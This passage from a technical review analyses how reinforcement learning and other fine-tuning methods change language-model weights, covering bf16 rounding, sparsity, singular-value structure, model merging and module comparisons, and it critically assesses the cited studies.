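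The paper describes its numerical precision inconsistently. The main text describes 32-bit master copies, but the appendix calls the main runs "pure BF16", which would mean that the lost updates never accumulated. When the experiment was repeated on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32-bit master copies, more than 99.4% of the BF16 weights still stayed the same at each step, so the per-step result doesn't depend on which description is right.

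The most direct evidence that rounding is responsible comes from Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, who examined the same training updates in four number formats. Their model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model trained with GRPO:

| Format | Fraction bits | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

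FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but FP16 uses three more bits for the fraction. Those extra bits alone make about four times as many weight changes visible.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm makes little difference to how many weights change. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that about 1% of the weights in Qwen3-8B changed per step under each of three algorithms. The share was somewhat higher in other models, reaching 2.56% in Llama3-8B. During reinforcement learning, one group of machines updates the model while another generates answers with it. All three teams measured the share of changed weights because sending only those weights between the groups greatly reduces network traffic.

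### From one step to a whole run

These figures cover single steps, so they are not comparable with those for whole training runs. Over a whole run, RLVR left between about a third and four-fifths of the weights unchanged in most released dense models. If each step changed a new random 1% of the weights, less than 2% would remain untouched after 400 steps, compared with 99% if every step changed the same 1%. The measured figures lie between these extremes, so many of the same weights must change repeatedly.

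Hu and colleagues observed this repetition directly. Early in the run, about half of the weights that changed in an update had already changed in a previous one, and by the tenth step about three-quarters had. Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from the training of their PRIME model and found that about 7% of the weights differed between one checkpoint and the next. The share of unchanged weights fell slowly and levelled off at around 80%. If the changes had fallen on random weights at that rate, less than a quarter of the weights would have been unchanged by the end.

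Although 32-bit master copies let small updates accumulate, many weights look unchanged even after a long run because the updates to a weight often cancel. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 1,280 updates (320 steps of four updates each) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A weight of 0.02 that moved up by the learning rate every time would reach a new stored value after 62 updates and finish about ten stored values away. If each update went up or down at random, the weight would typically finish only about 0.000036 from its start (√1,280 ≈ 36 times the learning rate) and would round back to its original value.

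The larger weights that change in the file are mostly those that training pushed consistently in one direction, while small weights can change without a consistent push. The whole-run count combines both groups.

### The dispute over the cause

Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the unchanged weights as ones that training never touched, and they describe about 70% of the weights in the PRIME model this way. They argue that a model needs little change to learn from text to which it already assigns a high probability. This would explain why updates are sparser in RLVR, where the model generates its own training text.

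This explanation accounts for the exceptions to the usual link between training method and sparsity. SFT changes few weights when a model trains on its own answers, and DPO changes many when the text is unfamiliar to the model. The explanation also fits RAFT++, which left 69.4% of weights unchanged. RAFT++ repeatedly generates answers and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. But some of these models came from public releases, so their learning rates may differ as well as their data.

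The proposed mechanism also conflicts with the finding that about 99% of gradients are non-zero, which means training acted on most weights. Weaker gradients wouldn't explain the unchanged weights either, because Adam largely corrects for gradient size. If every gradient were ten times smaller, the steps would be almost the same size. Familiar text could still produce fewer changes if its gradients agree less from batch to batch and so cancel more often. Testing this would require tracking Adam's two running averages during training, which Miahi and Belilovsky planned to do but had not yet done.

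One series of runs tested whether the model's answers have to be fresh. The model generated new answers only every 32 steps, so most updates used text from a slightly older version of the model. More than 98.5% of weights still stayed the same at each step. This shows that small mismatches between the text and the current model make little difference, though even text from 31 steps earlier is very close to what the current model would write.

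Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the sparsity to small learning rates combined with rounding. Reinforcement learning needs small rates because it becomes unstable at larger ones (above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in their runs). SFT tolerates larger rates. DeepSeek started SFT of V3-Base at 5 × 10⁻⁵, where two steps in the same direction would be enough to change a weight of 0.02. This explains much of the gap between SFT and RLVR without referring to the training text. But it mainly explains single steps, and it doesn't predict which of the larger weights will receive updates in a consistent direction over hundreds of steps.

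Zhu and colleagues try to explain that too, with what they call the Three-Gate Theory. The first gate limits how much one step can change the model's behaviour. They measure the change with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers before and after the step. If this divergence is at most K, the size of the weight change is at most about

√(2K / μ)

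where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the weights move. Curvature here means how sharply the model's outputs respond to a change in the weights.

The second gate is the parent model's geometry, which determines the direction of the limited step. Moving the weights a short distance d in a direction with curvature h uses about ½hd² of the permitted divergence. For the same divergence, the weights can therefore move ten times as far in a direction with curvature 1 as in one with curvature 100. Zhu and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model some highly sensitive directions, and that RLVR mostly moves the weights in other directions. Calculating the curvature of such large models takes too much computation, so they approximate the sensitive parts with principal weights, the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the parent's weight matrix.

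Rounding, the third gate, hides changes where RLVR makes only small updates, so an uneven pattern of changes looks sparse. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't be the cause of this apparent sparsity, because their training software stores the optimiser's running averages and accumulates gradients in 32 bits.

The mathematics supports the first gate, the limit on divergence, better than the second, the steering of updates by the parent model's geometry. The limit allows large weight changes in directions that barely affect the model's output, but it doesn't cause the optimiser to move in those directions. The claim that the geometry steers the updates therefore depends on experiments.

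### Tests of the explanations

Raising the learning rate should reveal movement that rounding hides, but it won't move a weight that has no gradient. When Zhu and colleagues raised the rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, though they give no percentages. Miahi and Belilovsky tried several rates and also found more changes at higher ones. The start of their ordinary runs fits this pattern too. The learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, and the share of unchanged weights fell to its lowest point, about 98%, around step 20. It recovered over the next 20 to 30 steps, as Adam's running averages settled. These results are strong evidence against the idea that most weights receive no gradient.

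Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in 32-bit precision and found no sparsity, while the models performed identically. They report this briefly and without percentages, but it agrees with the 99.46% that Hu and colleagues measured in 32-bit master copies. The equal performance suggests that the tiny changes lost to bf16 rounding made little difference to the task. This test doesn't refute the Three-Gate Theory, because almost any movement counts as a change in 32 bits. Every weight can change while most of the movement is still concentrated in a few places.

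The optional KL penalty for drift can't be the main reason so many weights stay unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

This test doesn't rule out the first gate, because that gate doesn't require an explicit KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit from the clipping rule alone, and their training runs also had no KL penalty.

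Shenfeld and colleagues provide better evidence that training on a model's own answers limits the change in its behaviour. They compared four ways of teaching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions, all without a KL penalty. GRPO and a simpler method that learned only from correct answers used the model's own output, while SFT and SimPO used answers from outside the model. At the same accuracy, the models trained on their own output had a much smaller KL divergence from the parent. GRPO and SimPO both learned from wrong answers, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether the method used wrong ones.

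This fits both the first gate and Mukherjee's emphasis on familiar text. But small changes in behaviour aren't enough to leave weights unchanged, since Shenfeld and colleagues found no unchanged weights in 32-bit training.

### Scrambling a layer's geometry

Zhu and colleagues altered a model's weights without altering what it computes, to test whether the parent model's geometry determines which weights change in fine-tuning. Rotating the value vectors in an attention layer changes almost all the numbers in the value matrix. Adjusting the output projection to cancel that rotation changes almost all of its numbers too, but keeps the layer's output the same.

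Researchers rotated layer 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base and shuffled the order of the attention heads in layer 20, in ways that left the model's output unchanged. They then trained the altered model with RLVR and compared its changed weights with those from a run that started from the original model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but remained high in the others.

Zhu and colleagues call the rotation result strong causal evidence that the parent's geometry is the source of the pattern. The result shows that the locations of the changes depend on the parent's weight values, not only on each weight's position in the architecture. It is much weaker evidence that RLVR avoids sensitive directions, because rotation also changes which weights are small.

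Suppose two weights, 0.03 and 0.0001, connect the same input to two coordinates of an attention head. A 45-degree rotation can turn them into about 0.0213 and 0.0211. Before the rotation, the second weight could change in a single step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Afterwards, both weights need 21 steps in the same direction to change. Rounding and weight size would therefore reduce the overlap even if training had no tendency to avoid sensitive directions. A more informative test would convert the 32-bit changes from the rotated model back to the original coordinates and check whether they match the changes in an ordinary run.

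Weight size also complicates the evidence that separate runs change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues calculate the overlap expected by chance as if every weight in a matrix were equally likely to change. In their own results, however, the changed weights included more of the parent's smallest weights than chance would predict. Two runs from the same parent start with the same small weights, so their changed weights would overlap more than this calculation predicts even if training pushed equally on every weight. Zhu and colleagues reasonably count weight size as part of the parent's geometry, so some of the overlap they attribute to geometry may come from rounding.

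Rounding clearly explains why so many weights look unchanged, and the learning rate probably explains much of the difference between training methods. It is still unclear how much of the pattern of where weights change would remain without rounding. Researchers could find out by comparing the sizes of the changes in 32-bit master copies from several runs, but released files usually contain only the bf16 versions.

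### Interpreting and comparing the files

If two models run in bf16 and a weight has the same stored value in both, it multiplies its input by the same number in both. Any difference in the models' behaviour must therefore come from weights that did change. In this sense, the sparsity of the changes is a real property of the released model, even though rounding produced it.

An unchanged value is poor evidence of how a weight behaved during training. The weight may have moved and returned, as some did in the PRIME model, or shifted by up to half the gap between adjacent bf16 values in an unreleased master copy. If the software kept weights only in bf16, thousands of updates in the same direction may have had no effect. An unchanged weight may also still be important, since the fine-tuned model uses it and the changed weights may depend on it.

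A bf16 value can also change by more than the underlying weight did. In the earlier example, the master copy had moved by 0.000063 after 21 steps, but the bf16 value had moved by 0.000122, almost twice as far. One step back would have restored the old bf16 value. A weight that differs by one gap may have barely crossed a rounding boundary, while a difference of ten gaps is evidence of sustained movement, so it is useful to report how many gaps the weights moved as well as how many weights changed.

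An analyst should check the number format of both files before counting changed weights. If the parent is in bf16 and the fine-tuned model is in 32 bits, nearly every weight may appear to have changed. Rounding both to bf16 makes the count comparable with other counts and allows an exact comparison without a tolerance. The original 32-bit values are better for measuring the size and direction of the changes because they preserve small ones. Models released in 8-bit formats need separate treatment.

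When comparing two runs from the same parent, the analyst should group the weights by their size in the parent and calculate the overlap expected by chance within each group. Otherwise, overlap among small weights, which change easily in both runs, can look like evidence of a shared mechanism.

Comparing models also requires knowing the learning rate, the number of updates and the optimiser. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for some of their own runs, Zhu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, and Miahi and Belilovsky used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for their main experiments. If each update moved a weight by exactly the learning rate, a weight of 0.02 would need 123, 62 and 21 updates in the same direction, respectively, before its stored value changed. Two models with the same number of unchanged weights can therefore have had quite different amounts of training.

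## The rank and direction of the changes

Counting changed weights treats each one separately, but a matrix acts on its input as a whole. Thousands of small changes can combine into one simple effect or scatter in thousands of unrelated directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) distinguishes these cases because it splits a matrix into separate effects and ranks them by strength.

### SVD by example

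SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is one direction of change. It responds to one input pattern, v, and adds one output pattern, u. The singular value σ is the strength of the change. The input patterns are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output patterns.

The small weight difference used earlier had 0.03 and 0.04 in its first row and zeros in its second. Suppose training had also nudged the second row:

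```
      ΔW              first direction     second direction

 0.030   0.040         0.03   0.04        0        0
 0.008  −0.006    =    0      0       +   0.008   −0.006
```

The first direction responds to the input (0.6, 0.8) and has a singular value of 0.05. The second responds to the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6) and has a singular value of 0.01. The rank is now two, the maximum for a matrix this small. But the first direction accounts for 96% of the squared size of the change, so dropping the second (called truncation) loses very little.

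Some researchers decompose ΔW like this. Others decompose the parent's matrix and the fine-tuned matrix separately and compare the results, which measures how the matrix's singular values and directions changed. In the example, the singular values are 0.825 and 0.509 in the parent and 0.810 and 0.541 in the fine-tuned matrix. The strongest input direction turned by about 3 degrees and the strongest output direction by about 4. These numbers are all quite different from the singular values of ΔW, which are 0.05 and 0.01.

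The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same change. If training multiplied every weight in a matrix by 1.4, ΔW would be 0.4 times the parent's matrix, which is a large change with as many directions as the matrix has. Comparing the two decompositions would show a much simpler change, in which every singular value grew by 40% and no direction turned. Something close to this happened in DeepSeek's distilled models.

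### Truncating DeepScaleR's change

The singular values were much larger after the R1 distillation (up to about 5) than after DeepScaleR's RLVR stage (up to 0.12). They also declined slowly after distillation, with even the weaker half around 40% as large as the strongest, whereas only a few directions stood out after RLVR.

The blogger who measured this in 2025 then tested whether the weaker directions matter. For each attention and feed-forward matrix, he kept only the 16, 64 or 256 strongest directions of DeepScaleR's change and added them to the parent model. Most of these matrices have room for 1,536 directions, so 64 is about 4% of them. In half of the test models he also copied DeepScaleR's embeddings, output head and normalisation layers. The test was AIME 2024 with majority voting, in which the model answers each problem several times and its most common answer counts:

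| Model | Majority of 8 | Majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 52.7% | 59.0% |
| 16 directions, other parts copied | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| 64 directions, other parts copied | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 256 directions, other parts copied | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 16 directions only | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| 64 directions only | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| 256 directions only | 54.2% | 56.7% |

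In the main result, the model truncated to 64 directions scored 2.3 points higher than the full model on AIME 2024. The exam has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so the lead is less than one problem. Fractional differences are possible because each score averages over many sampled answers. The published error ranges come from resampling answers to the same 30 problems, so they leave out the variation due to which problems were on the exam. For a score near 60%, that variation alone gives a standard error of about 9 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model answered the same problems, but a lead this small is still no evidence that truncation helps. The model with 256 directions also scored lower than the one with 64, which is odd.

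Majority voting over 32 answers is an insensitive test here. DeepScaleR's model card reports a 14-point gain for single answers, but with voting the gain is only 4 points. The majority-of-8 column is more informative. All six truncated models scored at least 51.7%, compared with 43.3% for the parent and 52.7% for DeepScaleR. This is decent evidence that a small share of the directions provides most of the benefit, at least for this model and exam.

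### Full rank and low rank

This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning makes nearly full-rank updates to almost every matrix, with over 99% of the maximum possible rank. They concluded that the few weights that change span almost everything the matrices can represent.

Both results can be true, because rank counts every singular value above zero, however small. In the example, the direction with strength 0.01 adds as much to the rank as the one with strength 0.05. Sparse changes can have full rank too, as in the earlier example with two changed weights on the diagonal.

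Rounding almost guarantees a high rank. For a change to have rank one, every row must be an exact multiple of the same vector, and storing the weights in bf16 breaks those proportions. A weight of 0.02 can be off by up to 0.000061 after rounding. Random errors of that size in a matrix with 1,536 rows and columns would add some strength in practically every direction, but at most about 0.005. The strongest direction in DeepScaleR's change is more than twenty times as strong. Counting non-zero directions would therefore give full rank even if training had pushed the matrix in a single direction.

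A rank close to the maximum shows very little about how complicated the learned change is. The number of directions the model needs to keep its new ability is more useful, but measuring it requires running truncated models.

### One direction per matrix

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction of ΔW in each matrix, rather than 64, and added it to the parent. They report that this recovered an average of 99.17% of the reasoning ability across their reinforcement learning models.

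Cai and colleagues calculate that percentage by dividing the truncated model's accuracy by the fully trained model's accuracy, so it counts the parent's existing ability as recovered. If a parent solved 70% of problems and the trained model 80%, the unchanged parent would score 87.5% on this measure. One of their side experiments comes closer to measuring the gain from training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play on Kuhn poker, a very small card game, and tested it against one of Google's Gemini models. It won 3% of games after 5% of the training and 65% at the end. With only the strongest directions kept, it won 62%, which preserved about 95% of the improvement since the early checkpoint.

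Cai and colleagues also scale the direction up to the size of the whole ΔW before adding it to the parent. In their model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the strongest direction made up 19.3% of the size of the change on average, so scaling makes it about five times stronger than training did. When they varied the strength, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and peaked at about 70% of the full size, which is still well above the direction's strength in the trained model. One direction per matrix can therefore produce nearly the whole gain when amplified, but in the trained model the other directions probably contribute much of it. Several of the next-strongest directions also improved reasoning substantially when they added each one alone.

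They ran the same test on other kinds of training and scored each truncated model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, relative to its fully trained version:

| Training | Average size of change | Share of size in strongest direction | Strongest direction only | Top 1% of directions | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 23.3% |
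| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 12.3% | 46.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 64.5% | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 71.5% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row differs sharply from the last, but it shows damage as well as missing ability. Wu and colleagues report that the distilled model's parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solves 71% of MATH problems with nothing added, so a score near zero means that the added direction broke the model. Stretching is probably the cause, since it makes the strongest direction of an already large change about eight times stronger. But stretching can't explain the last column. The strongest 90% of directions hold at least 90% of the squared size, so they need stretching by less than 6%. The distilled model still lost three-quarters of its accuracy there, which suggests that distillation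 needs nearly all of its directions together.

It is less clear whether this difference comes from using reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The five rows fall in the same order by size of change as by accuracy after truncation, so size could also explain the result. If fine-tuning barely changed a model's weights, removing part of that change can't reduce accuracy much. By these figures, the SFT change was about a thousand times as large as the DAPO change, and Cai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT. An SFT run that changed the weights as little as the DAPO run did would distinguish between the two explanations.

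The DAPO change also isn't low-rank in the sense of being concentrated in a few directions. The top 1% of its directions hold 36.5% of its size (only 13% of the squared size), compared with 29.3% for distillation. Most of the RLVR change lies outside the directions that matter for accuracy, and much of it may be noise that built up during training.

Cai and colleagues found that the strongest direction also shifts along a nearly straight line as training continues, and they extrapolated that line to skip some of the training. With 40% of the DAPO run complete, Qwen3-8B averaged 46.3% on six benchmarks. Extrapolating the strongest directions raised this to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for the finished model. They used MATH-500 test scores to fit the line, but scores also improved on the other five benchmarks.

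It is easier to see how so little could do so much by looking at what a single direction does. Its contribution to a matrix's output is

σ₁u₁ (v₁ · h)

where h is the input. When the input matches v₁, the matrix adds more of u₁, so the direction works like one adjustable reflex. Cai and colleagues gave the parent only the first 20 tokens of the truncated model's answers and let it continue, and it came close to the performance of the fully trained model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, needed only two tokens. Starting every answer with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay" raised the base model Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78% on MATH-500, while its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Their own reinforcement learning run raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65. A small, targeted weight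 edit that made the opening more likely gave a similar gain. If much of what RLVR teaches such models is to start in the right way, a very simple change to each matrix could be enough.

### Spectral drift and principal weights

None of this shows how the changes relate to the matrix they were added to. Zhu and colleagues argue that the few strong directions of change in SFT reinforce the parent's own strongest directions, while those in RLVR lie where the parent was weak. They decompose the parent's matrix W₀ and the fine-tuned matrix W₊ separately and compare them with three measures.

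Principal angles measure how far the strongest directions have turned. For the k strongest output directions of each matrix, collected in U₀ and U₊, the angles satisfy

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(U₀ᵀU₊)

and the same formula with V covers the input directions. If all angles are zero, both matrices have the same leading subspace. The second measure, the normalised spectral shift, compares the two lists of singular values:

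NSS = ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖

In the worked example it is 3.6%.

Zhu and colleagues applied both to an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model that went through SFT and then RLVR, to a 1.5-billion-weight model after a very long RLVR run, and to the two Qwen3-14B models that reached similar maths scores by different routes. RLVR barely rotated the leading directions and left the singular values almost identical to the parent's. SFT rotated the directions much further and changed the values more. Six agents trained with reinforcement learning and two chat models trained on preferences showed the same stability as the RLVR models, so it isn't specific to reasoning.

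These results follow largely from the size of the updates. Zhu and colleagues prove that no singular value can move further than the largest singular value of ΔW, and that the leading directions can turn only slightly if ΔW is small compared with the gap between neighbouring singular values. The spectral shift likewise can't exceed the size of ΔW relative to the parent, which is 5.3% in the example. Because RLVR makes small changes, the angles and shifts should be small even if the changes pointed in random directions. Showing that RLVR steers away from the parent's main directions would require comparing its changes with random ones of the same size.

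The third measure tests more directly where the changes fall. Zhu and colleagues count how many of the weights that RLVR changed are principal weights, which are the largest entries in a version of the parent's matrix that keeps only its k strongest directions. If principal weights make up half of the matrix, about half of randomly placed changes would fall on them. RLVR's changes fell on principal weights less often than chance would predict, and the overlap was lower still when principal weights that were also small were excluded.

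Rounding could produce both results, because principal weights tend to be large and bf16 rounding hides small changes to large weights. The finding correctly describes the released files. The Three-Gate Theory requires it to describe the underlying training too, but checking that would require the 32-bit master copies, which would show the changes that rounding hides.

### Scaling and rotation in distilled models

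He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, made the same kind of comparison for distillation and instruction tuning, and found two regularities. The first concerns singular values. They divided each singular value of the fine-tuned matrix by the matching one in the parent. Within a model, the ratios were nearly constant, both within a matrix and from layer to layer. Their averages over the strongest 90% of singular values were:

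| Parent | Compared model | Query, key, value | Output projection | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruction-tuned | 0.90–0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-distilled | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | General Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.65–0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.90–0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-distilled | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
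| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | General Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64–0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-distilled | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-distilled | 0.99 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

The general Qwen models serve as a control because they have the same architecture as the mathematical ones but different pretraining data. Their ratios vary far more. For the query matrices of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation of the ratios is 0.17, compared with 0.005 for instruction tuning.

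In all four distilled models, the singular values of the attention output projection, W_o, grew by 36% to 41%, while those of the other weight matrices stayed within 5% of the parent model's. None of the instruction-tuned models shows this pattern. Because W_o multiplies the combined outputs of the attention heads, a larger W_o increases attention's contribution to the residual stream.

This also reconciles He and Cao's findings with those of Zhu and colleagues, who report that SFT distorts the spectrum. Multiplying every singular value by 1.38 does not change their relative sizes, but it produces a normalised spectral shift of 38%.

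He and Cao take the large output projection as a mark of reasoning models, but DeepSeek made all four distilled models in the table, with the same data and presumably much the same software. A factor this uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across the layers of the 7-billion-weight model, could just as well come from a peculiarity of that training as from the long solutions. Distilled models from another developer would be a better test. Training settings may also explain why all the matrices in the instruction-tuned Qwen-Math models shrank by about 10%, which did not happen in the other two families. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, could do this without teaching the model anything.

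To test whether the fine details of the singular values matter, He and Cao replaced them with the parent's values multiplied by one rounded factor per type of matrix (1.4 for the distilled models' output projections and 1.0 for the rest). The distilled 1.5-billion-weight model's score rose from 62.9% to 69.5% on GSM8K's school maths problems and from 32.7% to 41.5% on MATH-500. The apparent improvement probably comes from the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which cuts off many of a reasoning model's solutions. After the replacement, the average GSM8K answer fell from 540 to 427 tokens, so more answers would have fit within the limit. The test shows that the model can work without its own singular values, but because the factor of 1.4 stayed in place, it doesn't show that the model needs that factor.

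When He and Cao used the general Qwen model's singular values instead, accuracy fell to zero, which they read as proof that the parent's distribution is essential. But the general model's values are about a third smaller, and they applied the same factors, so every matrix shrank by about a third. That shrinkage alone might break a model.

The second regularity concerns directions. Training turns the input and output directions of each matrix, and He and Cao found that both sets turn in almost the same way, so that

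W_fine-tuned ≈ (U Q)(αΣ)(V Q)ᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the parent's decomposition, α is the scaling factor and Q is the shared rotation. Across the differently pretrained models the match was much weaker. When they undid the rotation on the input side of the attention matrices only, the models produced nonsense and scored zero on every test. When they then turned the inputs by the rotation measured on the output side, the distilled model recovered to 61.5% on GSM8K, close to its original 62.9%.

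He and Cao conclude that the shared rotation encodes what the model learned. There is a simpler explanation, which is that any small change to a matrix produces matched rotations. Take a matrix with 1 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Turning both its input and output directions by 45 degrees gives

```
 0.995   0.005
 0.005   0.995
```

The directions have turned a long way, but the matrix has changed by only 0.01 because the two singular values were almost equal to begin with. Turning only the output directions by 45 degrees would change the matrix by 1.08, more than a hundred times as much. Large matrices have many nearly equal singular values, so a small change can turn the corresponding directions a long way, but only if the input and output directions turn together.

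On this view, undoing one side amounts to making a huge, random-looking change to every attention matrix, so the collapse is expected. The weaker match between the differently pretrained models is also consistent with this view, because those models are much further apart. He and Cao also saw both patterns after reinforcement learning with GRPO and PPO. They take this as a sign of a general law of post-training, but it may instead be a general property of small changes.

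### Same positions, different directions

Independent RLVR runs from the same parent can change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular changes and −1 for opposite ones. Wu and colleagues found cosines near zero in nearly every layer, both between DeepScaleR and RLinf-math and between two 7-billion-weight models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

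But RLVR runs from the same parent tend to change the same weights, far more than chance would predict. In the 7-billion-weight pair, one run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other 23.3%, so about 3.3% would be in both sets by chance, but 11.5% were. Almost exactly half of those shared weights (5.6% of the model) moved in opposite directions, so the products of matching and opposite signs cancel in the cosine.

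The small weights that both runs inherit from the parent probably explain much of this, since they change easily in either direction. The sign of each change depends on which problems came up and which answers the model wrote, and these differ between runs.

Some pairs of models changed in more similar directions. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder moved only about a tenth of their shared weights in opposite directions. If all the changes were the same size, the cosine between the two models' changes would be about 0.56. DeepScaleR and E1-Math moved only 0.56% of all weights in opposite directions, compared with 6.5% for DeepScaleR and RLinf-math. Such strong agreement could mean that one model was trained from the other, so it would be wise to check the models' histories before treating the runs as independent.

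Wu and colleagues connect the near-zero cosines to a practical failure. Model merging combines fine-tuned models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. These are their results on MATH:

| Models merged | Training | Shared parent | Each model | Average of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR and RLinf-math | RLVR | 33.9% | 52.8%, 67.5% | 47.3% |
| lul-SFT and MiniMath | SFT | 33.9% | 40.8%, 57.2% | 45.3% |
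| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | RLVR | 71.5% | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and GPG | RLVR | 71.5% | 72.5%, 77.6% | 63.3% |
| Oat-Zero and GPG | RLVR | 71.5% | 80.1%, 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Aryabhata and Satori-SFT | SFT | 71.5% | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% |

Averaging failed most clearly for the 7-billion-weight RLVR models, where every average did worse than the parent model, as if the two rounds of training had interfered with each other. More elaborate merging methods, which drop small changes or resolve sign conflicts by vote, mostly did no better. Merging the smaller RLVR pair preserved some of the gain from training, though less than either model had alone.

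The contrast with SFT is weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest. The smaller SFT pair also merged badly on MATH. Merging the larger pair only returned MATH accuracy to the parent's level, after SFT had lowered one of the two models to 45.5%. On GSM8K, the larger merged model did beat both models it was made from, scoring 94.2% against 86.8% and 86.2%. Wu and colleagues tested just one SFT pair of each size, so these results may reflect the particular models as much as SFT.

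Perpendicular changes alone don't explain why merging fails. Averaging halves each change, which should weaken both models' gains, but it shouldn't push accuracy below the parent's unless the two changes also interfere when the model runs. Weights that moved in opposite directions cause only part of that interference. Merging DeepScaleR with DeepCoder cut the score on HumanEval, a programming test, to 15.2%, although only 1.9% of the weights had moved in opposite directions. The two models had scored 32.9% and 36.6% before merging. When two changes to a weight clash, Wu and colleagues' method keeps the one to which the model's output is more sensitive. This brought the HumanEval score back to 30.9% and raised the first of the 7-billion-weight RLVR pairs to 70.8% on MATH, still slightly below the parent.

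A near-zero cosine is also weaker evidence of different solutions than it looks. If two runs had the same strongest direction in a matrix, with the 19.3% share of the size that Cai and colleagues measured, and were otherwise unrelated, their cosine would be 0.193 × 0.193, or about 0.04. Two models could therefore share the direction responsible for most of the gain and still look almost perpendicular. The merging results are evidence against such a shared direction, because averaging would leave it at full strength while halving the rest. Comparing the two runs' strongest directions, matrix by matrix, would be a more direct check than comparing the whole changes.

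## Comparing modules and swapping them between models

Singular values describe the change inside a single matrix. A coarser method is to group the matrices by type (query, key, value, output projection and the three feed-forward matrices) and find which type changed most. A researcher can then copy the matrices of that type from the reasoning model into its parent and test whether the parent reasons better. Copying them requires no training because the two models have the same architecture, so each matrix fits in its counterpart's place.

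Shao and Wu ran four tests, which they call stethoscopes, on DeepSeek's distilled models. They measured how much each module's weights changed, swapped modules between models, retrained with most modules frozen, and disabled modules. They concluded that the output projection is the most important module for reasoning, and possibly the only one that matters much.

### Distances by type of matrix

Shao and Wu calculated the size of ΔW for each matrix in each layer. In the 14B and 32B models, the output projection changed at least twice as much as any other module. It also changed the most in the 7B, 8B and 70B models. It came second in the 1.5B model, where they call the signal less clear.

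Raw distances depend on how many weights a matrix has. If every weight moved by the same typical amount, a matrix with four times as many weights would show twice the distance. In *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), which compares a medical model with its general-purpose counterpart, the feed-forward matrices accounted for 87.8% of the squared size of the change, but they also held 87.4% of the weights.

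Accounting for matrix size strengthens Shao and Wu's finding for the feed-forward layers. In the 32B model, each of the three types of feed-forward matrix has about 9 billion weights, compared with 1.7 billion for the output projection. If every weight had moved equally, each feed-forward type would have moved about 2.3 times as far as the output projection. Each moved at most half as far, so a typical weight in the output projection moved at least 4.6 times as much as a typical feed-forward weight. The query matrices are the same size as the output projections, so that comparison needs no adjustment. The key and value matrices are about five times smaller, which could alone explain why the output projection moved twice as far as they did.

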